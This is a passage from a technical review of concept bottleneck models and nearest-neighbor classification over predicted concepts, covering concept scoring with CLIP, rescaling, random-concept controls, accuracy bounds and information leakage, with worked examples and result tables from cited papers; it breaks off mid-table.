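$$w\cdot z=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $z$ is the embedding, $w$ is the concept's list of weights and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Only the angle depends on how well the image's direction matches the concept's. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) finds that the lengths dominate the scores in standard models on the Caltech birds. Images with longer embeddings have more saturated concepts, whose scores are extreme.

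This can change the nearest neighbor. Suppose a query has logits of 3 for yellow belly, −3 for hooked beak and −2 for webbed feet. A stored bird with the same features but an embedding twice as long has logits of 6, −6 and −4, so its squared distance is 9 + 9 + 4 = 22. A second stored bird has webbed feet and logits of 3, −3 and 2. Its squared distance is 16, so it is nearer despite having different feet. With probabilities instead of logits, the squared distances are about 0.01 and 0.58, so the first bird is nearer. Removing the lengths is not a good alternative, since the audit found that it severely reduced the model's performance.

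### Scoring images against phrases

Many recent extractors need no concept labels because they use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's image and text networks produce embeddings in the same space. The score for a concept is the dot product of the image's embedding and the embedding of a phrase such as "yellow belly".

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also automate the choice of vocabulary. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or another phrase, or apparently absent from the training images. This leaves 211 concepts for the birds and 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

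Their extractor learns a linear map from another network's embeddings to the concepts, rather than using the CLIP scores directly. Training makes each output rise and fall with the CLIP score for its phrase. They drop any concept whose output doesn't match its CLIP score closely enough.

Training standardizes each output before comparing it with CLIP, so multiplying an output by 10 would not change the loss, but it would multiply that concept's contribution to a squared distance by 100. A nearest-neighbor classifier that uses these outputs therefore has to rescale them first.

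Raw CLIP scores need rescaling too, because some phrases produce much more variable scores than others. Here is an invented example in which "near water" has a standard deviation of 0.04 and "yellow belly" one of 0.01:

| | Near water | Yellow belly | Squared distance, raw | Squared distance, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.26 | 0.23 | | |
| Stored bird A | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.0016 | 1 |
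| Stored bird B | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.0009 | 9 |

With raw scores, B is nearer because a difference that is small for "near water" outweighs one that is large for "yellow belly". Dividing each score by its standard deviation makes A nearer. A linear final step could learn a larger weight for "yellow belly", but an unweighted vote can't correct for the difference in scale.

*CHOQOLATE* rescales each concept to run from 0 to 1 on the training images. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each concept's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Only the division affects distances, because the mean cancels when we subtract one case from another.

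Rescaling gives irrelevant phrases as much influence as relevant ones. Tapli and colleagues propose checking a vocabulary before training. For each image, they turn the 100 highest rescaled scores into proportions and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and can be at most about 4.61.

| Vocabulary | ImageNet100 | Caltech birds |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 |
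| Terms from Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an entropy of 3.66 corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts and an entropy of 4.50 to about 90. On the bird images, the human-chosen attributes do only slightly better than the Roman law concepts, with the equivalent of about 74 equally strong concepts against 89. SAIL, the vision-language model in this test, may be poor at distinguishing fine details of plumage.

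### A distance on concepts is also a distance on the embedding

If each score is a dot product, then the whole list of scores is $s=Wz$, where $z$ is the image's embedding and each row of the matrix $W$ belongs to one concept. For a second image with embedding $z'$ and scores $s'$, the difference in scores is $s-s'=W(z-z')$. The squared distance is therefore

$$\lVert s-s'\rVert^2=\big(W(z-z')\big)^\top W(z-z')=(z-z')^\top W^\top W\,(z-z')$$

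The left side, an inspectable distance with one part per concept, equals the right side, a Mahalanobis distance on the unnamed embedding with $M=W^\top W$. The two sides remain equal under rescaling and feature weights, which only multiply the rows of $W$ by constants.

A small example shows how little the names may contribute. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The score for "yellow belly" is $z_1+z_2$ and the score for "webbed feet" is $z_1-z_2$. If two images differ by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ in the embedding, their squared distance over concepts is

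$$(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2+(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)^2=2\,(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2)$$

This is twice the squared distance in the embedding, so both give the same neighbors. Swapping the two names would not change the vote, but the explanation would refer to feet instead of bellies.

How much information survives depends on the rank of $W$. If there are fewer concepts than embedding coordinates, some differences between embeddings have no effect on any score, and two different images can be at distance 0. If $W$ has full column rank, which requires at least as many concepts as coordinates, different embeddings always have different scores. The distance is then a true metric on the embedding, and we can recover the embedding exactly:

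$$z=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top s$$

The scores then contain everything in the embedding, including properties that no phrase in the vocabulary describes. Large vocabularies can have as many concepts as the embedding has coordinates. Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, more than the underlying network's 2,048 coordinates, but only 211 for birds, where the network had 512.

Converting the scores to probabilities changes the distances but doesn't remove the information. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck as a sigmoid applied to a linear map of the embedding. The sigmoid is reversible, so in principle we can undo it and recover the embedding as before, unless the probabilities have been rounded to yes or no.

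### Meaningless concepts

A vocabulary can preserve the distances between embeddings even if its concepts are meaningless. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that enough random linear scores will approximately preserve all the distances within a finite set of points, up to a common scale. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) applies a version of the lemma to image embeddings. If the embeddings lie near a surface with few dimensions, the number of scores can be much smaller than the number of embedding coordinates.

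Schmalwasser and colleagues use this to explain the accuracy of models with a trained final step, but the lemma is about distances, so it also applies directly to neighbor voting. With enough random scores, a query will have almost the same neighbors as in the embedding, apart from near-ties. Phrases about birds are not random directions, so they stretch some differences and shrink others, which may improve or harm the vote.

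Linear final steps have an even simpler problem. If the extractor computes $W_c z$ and the final step multiplies the result by another matrix $W_F$, the label depends on

$$W_F W_c\,z=Wz$$

where $W$ is now the product of the two matrices. Tapli and colleagues point out that this is just a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier on the embedding, and that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. Linear models with random strings or terms from Roman law as concepts were over 85% accurate on ImageNet100. Replacing relevant concepts with random ones made almost no difference.

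The number of concepts limits how closely such a model can match a given linear probe. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a bound on the expected squared error when the concept layer is random. The bound is proportional to $1-k/d$ for $k$ concepts and $d$ embedding coordinates, so it reaches zero when $k=d$.

A neighbor vote on predicted concepts can reduce to a neighbor vote on the embedding, but not to a linear probe. An unweighted vote should be more sensitive to the choice of concepts than a trained final step, because only the trained step can undo the stretching in $W_c$. We could test this by replacing the concept phrases with random strings and counting how many neighbors stay the same.

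### The proposed remedy

Tapli and colleagues' solution is to make the extractor nonlinear by putting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers. The extractor learns to reproduce the rescaled scores from the vision-language model. The ReLU prevents the two layers from merging with the final step into one matrix. With this extractor, switching to random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

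The nonlinear model was less accurate than a linear probe, so Tapli and colleagues also trained its final step to imitate the probe's outputs, a technique called distillation. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the probe.

The remedy is limited for a neighbor vote because the ReLU separates the vote from one unnamed embedding but leaves it tied to the vision-language model's. The extractor's targets are dot products between image and phrase embeddings, so they are linear in that model's embedding. The better the extractor reproduces them, the closer its distances come to the $W^\top W$ distance on that embedding. Tapli and colleagues also acknowledge that the distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

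### Wrong concepts that still give the right label

Accuracy is weak evidence that a named score measures what its name suggests. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on artificial images of shapes with known colors and textures, divided into 36 classes. They obtained concept labels in several ways and trained an extractor on each set. They then compared a trained final step with a fixed rule that would classify every image correctly if the concepts were correct.

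| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained final step | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them randomly altered | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels on unrelated patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The trained final step was nearly perfect every time, even when the concepts were badly wrong. Random errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but consistent errors, such as labeling every picture of water as containing a boat, did not average out. Grounding DINO scored 85% even though it rarely recognized these shapes and textures. When most concepts are absent from most images, an extractor can score well by answering "no".

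The fixed rule requires true concept values, as a vote over stored annotations would. Such a vote would probably also fail when the extractor is wrong, and the failure would be easy to notice. With a vote over stored predictions, the extractor's errors could go unnoticed. For example, if the extractor reports a boat in every picture of water, two pictures of water match on "boat". The label may be right because both show water, but the explanation cites a boat that isn't there.

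### Concept-based Similarity Reasoning

Basing a concept score on examples can make it easier to check. Barbiero describes an extractor that decides whether an object is round by comparing its embedding with those of round objects (an apple and a ball) and objects that aren't round (a fridge and a book). *CoProNN* (2024) generates pictures of each concept with an image generator, finds the ones closest to the query in a network's embedding, and uses a vote among them to estimate which concepts are present. The vote assigns concepts, not the label, which the classifier being explained has already chosen.

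Huy and colleagues' Concept-based Similarity Reasoning (CSR) uses examples of concepts to diagnose disease. It is modeled on the atlases in which radiologists look up typical signs, such as fluid in the lung. Building and using the classifier takes five steps:

1. Train a network to predict which concepts are present in a medical image. The network divides the image into patches, gives each patch an embedding and computes how strongly it suggests each concept.
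2. For each concept in a training image, average the patch embeddings, giving more weight to patches that suggest the concept more strongly.
3. Learn a set of prototypes for each concept, 100 in these experiments. Training adjusts the embedding so that each average is close to prototypes of its own concept and far from those of others. Each prototype is then replaced by the nearest real example, so that a doctor can look at the image it came from.
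4. Compare every prototype with every patch of the new image and keep the highest similarity.
5. Feed these similarities to a task head, such as a single linear layer, which predicts the disease.

If $p$ is a prototype and $z_{h,w}$ is the adjusted embedding of the patch at position $(h,w)$, the score in step 4 is

$$s_p=\max_{h,w}\cos(p,z_{h,w})$$

Taking the maximum allows a sign to match wherever it appears in the lung. CSR can show the doctor the matching patch beside the prototype's source image, with a score such as 0.85 for "lung fluid".

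The table gives macro F1 scores, which average F1 over all classes so rare diseases count as much as common ones. The last column is for methods that learn prototypes without named concepts.

| Dataset | CSR | Joint concept bottleneck | Best unnamed prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBX11K, chest X-rays | 94.4 | 88.6 | 94.1 |
| VinDr-CXR, chest X-rays | 54.6 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| ISIC, skin images | 71.5 | 45.5 | 69.9 |

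CSR had the highest score on all three, though its lead on TBX11K is tiny. The linear layer makes the decision from all the similarities at once, so these results don't measure neighbor voting. CSR's explanation is also incomplete, because it shows only the most similar prototype for each concept, while the task head uses all 100.

Doctors can correct CSR in three ways. Before deployment, they can delete prototypes that show something irrelevant. When reviewing a diagnosis, they can reject a concept, which sets all its similarities to zero, or draw boxes around areas that the classifier should focus on or ignore.

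Huy and colleagues tested the corrections on TBX11K. A doctor deleted 14 of the 1,400 prototypes, which lowered the F1 score from 94.4 to 94.0. But the strongest match for tuberculosis fell inside the annotated area 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. Some of the original accuracy may therefore have come from irrelevant cues. In a separate test, a medical student corrected only the cases where the two likeliest diagnoses were within 0.3 in probability. Rejecting concepts raised the score to 95.1, drawing boxes raised it to 94.7, and doing both raised it to 94.9.

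CSR's concepts have names, but it measures similarity within each concept in an embedding. A doctor can see that two patches both count as "lung fluid" and where they are, but can't break their similarity of 0.85 down into shape, density or position. The distance in *Interpretable Concept-based Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) has the same limitation. It is a weighted average of one embedding distance per concept, so a reader can see exactly how much each named concept contributes to the total but can't break that contribution down further.

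### Direct tests of the vote

Few experiments test nearest-neighbor voting on predicted concepts. The clearest is still Sharmanska and colleagues' 2012 experiment, which used predicted animal attributes. Most later work measures related but different things.

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compares CLIP's scores for 312 concepts with the annotations on 5,790 bird photographs. Its training method brought the scores closer to the annotations and made the clusters for each species denser and easier to separate. This should help a nearest-neighbor vote, but the paper doesn't test one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

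*Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2025) compares a query's concept scores with one prototype per class, rather than with individual labeled images, and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity. With a single labeled image per class, this would be equivalent to one-nearest-neighbor classification if each prototype is that image's concept scores.

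*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches for similar images using concepts that a sparse autoencoder found in CLIP's embedding. In one example, the closest image was the same as in a search with the original embedding, and the second closest showed the same type of vehicle from another angle. Raising the "germany" concept and converting the result back to a CLIP embedding changed the second match from an Irish police car to a German one. But this required raising the concept's value from 0.3 to at least 20, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary differences in value affect the matches.

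A method called TIP-X comes closer, because labeled images do vote in it. Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta (2022), in *SuS-X*, designed it because CLIP's training matches images with text, not with other images. Two images can be equally close to a caption and still be near each other or far apart, so distances between image embeddings may be unreliable. TIP-X instead scores each image against the name of every class and turns the scores into proportions. If $q_i$ and $c_i$ are the proportions for class name $i$ in the query and a stored image, their difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

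$$D(q,c)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{c_i}$$

Each term belongs to one name, although a term can be negative. Stored images with a smaller divergence get more say in the vote.

In tests on 11 datasets with 1 to 16 labeled images per class, TIP-X was on average 0.91 percentage points more accurate than an earlier method that compares only image embeddings. When Udandarao and colleagues varied the weight of the score-based vote on three datasets, the best weight improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points over leaving the vote out.

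These gains suggest that comparing images through text can help, but they don't show how well named concepts would work alone, because TIP-X also adds CLIP's own prediction and a vote based on image embeddings. The coordinates are class names, so the explanation for matching two birds would be that both look like a crow. A direct test would use one extractor and compare four classifiers: a vote on its concept scores, a vote on its embedding, a vote on scores for random strings, and a linear classifier on the concept scores.

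## Why accuracy is lost, and how much

A nearest-neighbor classifier that uses named concepts can lose accuracy in three ways. The vocabulary may describe two classes identically, the extractor may get concept values wrong, or the distance measure and voting rule may be poorly suited to the task. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, even a perfect extractor can't separate two species that the vocabulary describes identically.

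Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measured the first two losses separately, using computer-drawn robots of two types. A robot's type depends on its body parts, and the researchers know every true concept value because their program draws the parts. They trained concept bottleneck models with two vocabularies, one containing the seven concepts that determine the type and the other containing twelve concepts that annotators might list after seeing a sample of robots. The second vocabulary replaced "pointy or flat feet" with six of the ten specific foot shapes.

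| Vocabulary | Accuracy with predicted concepts | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| The seven right concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve concepts, four foot shapes missing | 77.6% | 85.7% |

An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. With the right vocabulary, extractor errors lowered the concept model's accuracy by 7.5 points. After correction, the incomplete vocabulary still lowered it by 6.3 points, mostly because of errors on the 40% of test robots with an unlisted foot shape. The model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

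These models used a trained final step, but the missing shapes would also harm a neighbor vote. A robot with an unlisted foot shape has a "no" for all six listed shapes, while every stored robot has exactly one "yes". Every stored robot therefore differs from it by one foot concept, so feet can't affect which is nearest.

### Classes that share a description

Limiting a classifier to concepts can't improve on the best result possible with the full input. Let $x$ be an image and $c=g(x)$ the concept values computed from it. The best possible rule always picks the most probable label, so its error rates given the image and given the concepts are

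$$R^*(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\big],\qquad R^*(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_y P(y\mid c)\big]$$

and $R^*(c)\ge R^*(x)$. The reason is that any rule $h$ that uses the concepts is also a rule that uses the image, namely $h(g(x))$. The best rule for images must therefore do at least as well. The argument doesn't cover concepts that people annotate from outside knowledge, such as whether an animal is nocturnal, because these can add information that the image lacks.

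Suppose two species share one concept code, and 70% of the birds with that code belong to species X and 30% to species Y. The best rule always answers X and is wrong 30% of the time. A single-neighbor vote does worse. Every stored bird with the code is at distance 0, so the classifier has to pick one at random. It is wrong if the query is X and the neighbor is Y, or the reverse:

$$0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$$

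Using more neighbors reduces the error, because the majority among them is more likely to be X. The error is about 39% with three random neighbors and 31% with 25, but it never falls below 30%.

This example is the worst case that Cover and Hart's theorem allows. For two classes and an unlimited number of stored cases, the error rate of a single-neighbor vote satisfies

$$R^*\le R_{1NN}\le 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

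With $R^*=0.3$, the upper limit is 0.42. The familiar bound of twice the best possible error rate is a looser version of this one.

For a vote on concepts, the $R^*$ in the bound is $R^*(c)$. If the two species are easy to tell apart in photographs, $R^*(x)$ could be zero even though the vote is wrong 42% of the time. The theorem doesn't limit the error caused by a bad vocabulary, and Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible.

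A vocabulary needs at least $\log_2 l$ yes/no concepts to give $l$ classes different codes, so eight are enough for 200 bird species in principle. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this minimum to judge how compact a vocabulary is. Real vocabularies need many more, because people must be able to recognize each concept and because birds of the same species differ.

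Even 112 concepts may be far from enough to identify a bird's species reliably. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports a test of three kinds of classifier, none of them a neighbor vote, that received the human annotations for each photograph instead of the image. The best, a small neural network, identified the species 37.5% of the time. Annotation mistakes also affect this figure, because only one worker annotated each photograph. The audit treats it as a rough reference point, since a model that sees the image may detect degrees of a concept that a yes-or-no annotation leaves out.

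### Errors in the concept values

Larger vocabularies give the extractor more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each of $m$ concepts wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$. But an error affects the neighbor vote only if it changes which stored cases are nearest.

Suppose the extractor gets 3% of concepts wrong, and species A and B differ on three concepts. Memory holds one bird of each species, and the query belongs to A. The table shows how often the query is nearer to B, with ties split evenly.

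| Concepts in the vocabulary | Queries with at least one error | B nearer, stored values correct | B nearer, stored values also 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 60% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| 112 | 97% | 0.3% | 16% |

When the stored values are correct, an extractor error on a concept that A and B share adds 1 to both distances and cancels, so B is nearer only if the extractor gets at least two of the three distinguishing concepts wrong. When the stored values also have random errors, those errors usually fall on different concepts for each bird and don't cancel. With 112 concepts, the 109 that A and B share then only add noise to the comparison.

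Adding concepts therefore hurts accuracy here only because the new ones don't separate the species. If the number of distinguishing concepts grew in proportion, to 34 out of 112, B would almost never be nearer. Real errors are also not fully independent. When the stored values are predictions too, consistent errors cancel, as with the swimming ducks.

In some tasks, a single wrong concept can change the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to check completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A board is valid only if all 27 are valid, so one wrong concept can make a valid board look invalid. Lowering the image resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell made each concept detector only a few points less accurate, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half. One wrong concept can also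 change a neighbor vote when two classes differ only on that concept.

The concept labels used in training can also be wrong. When CLIP labeled the twelve robot concepts, a label-free concept model reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the standard concept model trained on true labels. The two models differ in other ways, so labeling errors may not account for the whole gap.

### A distance or vote that fits badly

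The Cover and Hart bound assumes unlimited data. With few stored examples, irrelevant concepts can make the vote wrong even if the vocabulary separates the classes perfectly and the extractor makes no mistakes. Suppose one concept determines the species, and 20 others are each present at random in half the birds of each species. With one stored bird per species and equal weights, the classifier picks the wrong species about 38% of the time. A linear final step with enough training data would learn to ignore the 20 irrelevant concepts, and learned feature weights can do the same for the vote.

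A linear final step fails on the earlier example of a species whose birds have either a yellow belly or a hooked beak but not both, because no fixed weights on the two concepts separate these birds from birds with both or neither. A neighbor vote can separate them if memory contains examples of each combination.

Researchers have rarely compared a neighbor vote with a linear final step on the same predicted concepts, so it is unclear how often either effect dominates. The closest comparisons use a trained network's embeddings instead. A plain vote on these was less accurate than the network in Ye and colleagues' tests and slightly more accurate in Vats and colleagues' tests on animals. An unweighted vote on hundreds of generated concepts would probably be less accurate than a linear final step, since many of the concepts are irrelevant to any given pair of classes.

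### Concept models and unrestricted networks

Most published figures compare a concept model with a classifier that uses the same backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the embeddings. Zhao and colleagues compared nine concept models with a linear probe on 11 image datasets, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network throughout. The table lists six of the concept models, including the team's own PS-CBM. Vocabulary sizes are averages over the datasets.

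| Model | Source of the concepts | Vocabulary | Caltech birds | ImageNet | Mean of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | GPT-4o, given class names and example images | 545 | 70.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| DN-CBM | Sparse autoencoder, named afterward | 8,192 | 66.6% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| VLG-CBM | Language model, with an object detector to find them | 732 | 68.0% | 65.7% | 75.8% |
| LaBo | Language model, separately for each class | 7,900 | 66.8% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
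| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | 718 | 58.6% | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| Res-CBM | A vocabulary that grows during training | 291 | 59.1% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Linear probe | None | None | 67.4% | 72.6% | 76.3% |

The means in the last column are plain averages of the 11 accuracies, and they differ by up to 2.3 points from the averages Zhao and colleagues report. By either set of averages, the best concept models lose no accuracy on this benchmark. PS-CBM beat the linear probe on all 11 datasets while using one-fifteenth as many concepts as DN-CBM.

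If PS-CBM's concept layer and final step are both linear, as is usual, the whole model amounts to a linear probe, so its advantage must come from training. One likely source is the stronger version of CLIP that helped to label the concepts. Another is the class labels, which enter the extractor's training because an image can count as having a concept only if the concept is on the list for its class.

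Vocabulary size matters when the vocabulary is small. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports that average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird images rose with the number of concepts and nearly leveled off at 300, though 50 already gave reasonable results. When Zhao and colleagues required a closer match between images and concepts, the average vocabulary shrank from 545 to 145 and average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 57.6%. The stricter threshold also changed the concept labels, so the smaller vocabulary may explain only part of the drop.

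Other comparisons are less favorable. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) limited each concept model to about 30 effective concepts, a measure of how many concepts the final step uses for each class. With either ResNet-50 or CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 as the backbone, the standard model without concepts was the most accurate on every dataset. But a sparse version of the standard model also did poorly, so much of the loss seems to come from keeping the explanation short, whether or not its parts have names.

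*CHOQOLATE* compresses further, combining 226 bird concepts into eight numbers before predicting the species. With ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 88% on 20 species to 76% on 50, 68% on 100 and 55% on all 200. The paper's main comparison reports 34% on the 200 species, so the exact accuracy there is uncertain, but eight numbers are clearly too few for 200 classes in this design.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its concept model, which learns from an ordinary network, matched or exceeded that network's accuracy across six datasets. The model used far fewer concepts than other methods that need no human annotation. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, it needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy.

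### Controls with random concepts

A larger vocabulary can close the accuracy gap because it separates classes that a smaller one confused, or simply because it preserves more of the embedding's information. As a control, researchers can replace the named concepts with the same number of random ones to distinguish these explanations.

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone. Each random concept was a random direction in the embedding. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy approached that of the model without a bottleneck. Named concepts from three common sources did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

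A few hundred random scores can be enough because embeddings tend to vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If the embeddings all lie in a subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly, so 1,000-coordinate embeddings in a 100-dimensional subspace would need only 100. A trained final step can learn to recover the embeddings, while a neighbor vote needs only the distances between them, which enough random scores roughly preserve.

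The design of the classifier can limit this effect. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a model that splits the decision into a hierarchy of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. With random concepts on CIFAR-10, it reached 75% accuracy, less than a standard concept model with the same number of concepts but still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Making the standard model's final step sparser also generally reduced how much it could extract from 60 random concepts.

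*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested VLG-CBM after replacing its bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza". In the examples shown, the model still identified the species correctly from one or two of these phrases. During training, VLG-CBM checks for a concept only in images of the classes it belongs to. Any detection of "bird pizza" comes from a small set of species, so the extractor can learn to recognize those species under that name. PS-CBM restricts its concept labels by class in a similar way, so it would be worth testing too.

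### Whether the trade-off is real

Those who consider the trade-off real can point to the inequality between $R^*(c)$ and $R^*(x)$, which no training method can remove. The robots illustrate this inequality. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three designs that pass extra image information to the final step. When the vocabulary lacked foot shapes, none of them beat the ordinary network, even with every listed concept corrected. One became 8 points more accurate when the researchers stopped training it to predict the incomplete concepts, because learning them had made that model's internal description of the image less useful for predicting the label.

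The opposing view is that the losses come from poor vocabularies and benchmarks. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models since 2020, and 72 of them used the Caltech birds dataset. The audit found that the majority-vote labels normally used for training agree with the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only annotations that workers were sure of, they agree on just 84%. A low score on such data may be due more to the annotations than to concepts in general.

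Well-chosen concepts can also raise accuracy. On the robots, the right concepts gave 92% accuracy after someone corrected them by supplying the true values, 4 points more than the ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues tested Sudoku models without such corrections, letting each model abstain when uncertain and requiring 99% accuracy on the boards it did label. At the higher resolution, the standard concept model labeled 80% of the boards and the ordinary network labeled 3%. The network had to learn all the rules at once from 1,000 boards, while the concept model learned to check each row, column and block separately.

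The inequality compares the best possible classifiers, so these results don't contradict it. A network trained on limited data can be far from the best possible, and concept labels give it extra information about the task. Using concepts should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when people define the label in terms of them, as with Sudoku, and more when the label depends on details that nobody has named.

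The two sides also disagree about what counts as a fair success. A concept model that matches an unrestricted network is evidence against the trade-off only if its concept scores still measure the concepts they are named after. The random-concept controls make that doubtful for many of the most accurate models. On the bird data, concept models have reported accuracies above 70%, while the human annotations are enough for only about 37.5%. The difference may come partly from legitimate visual detail and partly from leakage.

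The concept vocabulary sets a minimum error for any classifier that uses only the concepts, including neighbor voting. The accuracy gaps measured on benchmarks apply less directly to neighbor voting because they come from classifiers with a trained final step, which can ignore irrelevant concepts and correct for badly scaled scores. A plain vote on the same concepts could lose considerably more accuracy.

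## Leakage through predicted concepts

Some of concept models' accuracy on the Caltech birds dataset may come from leakage, which is information in the predicted concept values that the true values don't contain. Leakage is easy to miss because it often raises accuracy and can leave every yes-or-no concept prediction correct.

### Two kinds of leakage

The definitions use mutual information, the same quantity that filters use to score features. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ its predicted value and $Y$ the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the two conditions that recent work distinguishes. In *task leakage*, the predicted concept tells us more about the label than the true concept does:

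$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

In *inter-concept leakage*, it tells us more about some other concept $j$ than the true relation between the two concepts allows:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$$

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have yellow bellies. The true concept gives no information about a bird's species, so $I(C_i;Y)=0$. If an extractor always scores "yellow belly" at 0.97 for A and 0.91 for B, the score identifies the species and $I(\hat C_i;Y)$ is 1 bit, all of it leakage. If the score instead depended on whether the bird had webbed feet, and feet were unrelated to belly color, the leakage would be between concepts. A distance would then count a difference in feet twice, once under "webbed feet" and once under "yellow belly".

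Comparing two amounts of information can hide leakage. If an extractor loses some of what the true concept reveals about the label and picks up the same amount from elsewhere, the two sides are equal. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking what the predicted concepts add once we know all the true ones:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid\hat C,C)$$

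Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same formula but let $C$ stand for the hard values. By their definition, a model that passes on only hard values has no leakage.

None of these formulas separates improper information from useful detail. If the bellies of species Y are a paler yellow, a score of 0.91 may describe them fairly, but it still counts as leakage because the annotation is only "yes". A correct prediction can also count as leakage if the annotator made a mistake.

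### Two species with yellow bellies

Now suppose X and Y agree on every concept in the vocabulary, and memory holds one bird of each. A jointly trained extractor gives the stored X a yellow-belly score of 0.97 and the stored Y a score of 0.91. A query scores 0.96, and all the other scores are equal. The query is 0.01 from the stored X and 0.05 from the stored Y, so the classifier labels it X. The explanation would be that the query and the stored X both have yellow bellies, but the stored Y has one too.

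With hard values, all three birds have a 1 for yellow belly, and the two stored birds tie at distance 0. The classifier has to pick one at random, but the tie correctly shows that the vocabulary can't separate the species.

Joint training favors such a gap because it adds so little to the concept loss. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is the negative logarithm of its score, which is 0.03 for a score of 0.97 and 0.09 for 0.91. Koh and colleagues gave concept errors a weight of 0.01 for the birds, so the lower score adds only about 0.0006 to the total loss for a bird, while telling the two species apart can reduce the label loss by up to 0.69.

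The same gap can appear without joint training. An extractor trained only on concepts learns how likely annotators are to mark a concept, given everything in the image. If annotators marked "yellow belly" on 97% of the photographs of X and 91% of those of Y, an extractor that can recognize the species minimizes its loss by giving scores that average 0.97 for X and 0.91 for Y. Replacing each annotation with the majority vote for its species would remove this cause.

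Leakage can also cause a user's correction to make the label wrong. Suppose a query of species Y scores 0.92 for yellow belly. It is classified correctly because its distance is 0.01 to the stored Y and 0.05 to the stored X. A user then checks the photograph, confirms that the belly is yellow, as the extractor had predicted, and sets the score to 1. The distances become 0.09 to Y and 0.03 to X, so the classifier now mislabels the query as X.

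### How weights and scaling enlarge the gap

A difference of 0.04 between two distances would often be lost among small differences in other scores. Feature weights can make it decisive. In this example, small variations in the beak scores favor Y:

| | Yellow belly | Hooked beak | Distance, equal weights | Distance, weight of 3 on belly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.96 | 0.02 | | |
| Stored X | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
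| Stored Y | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

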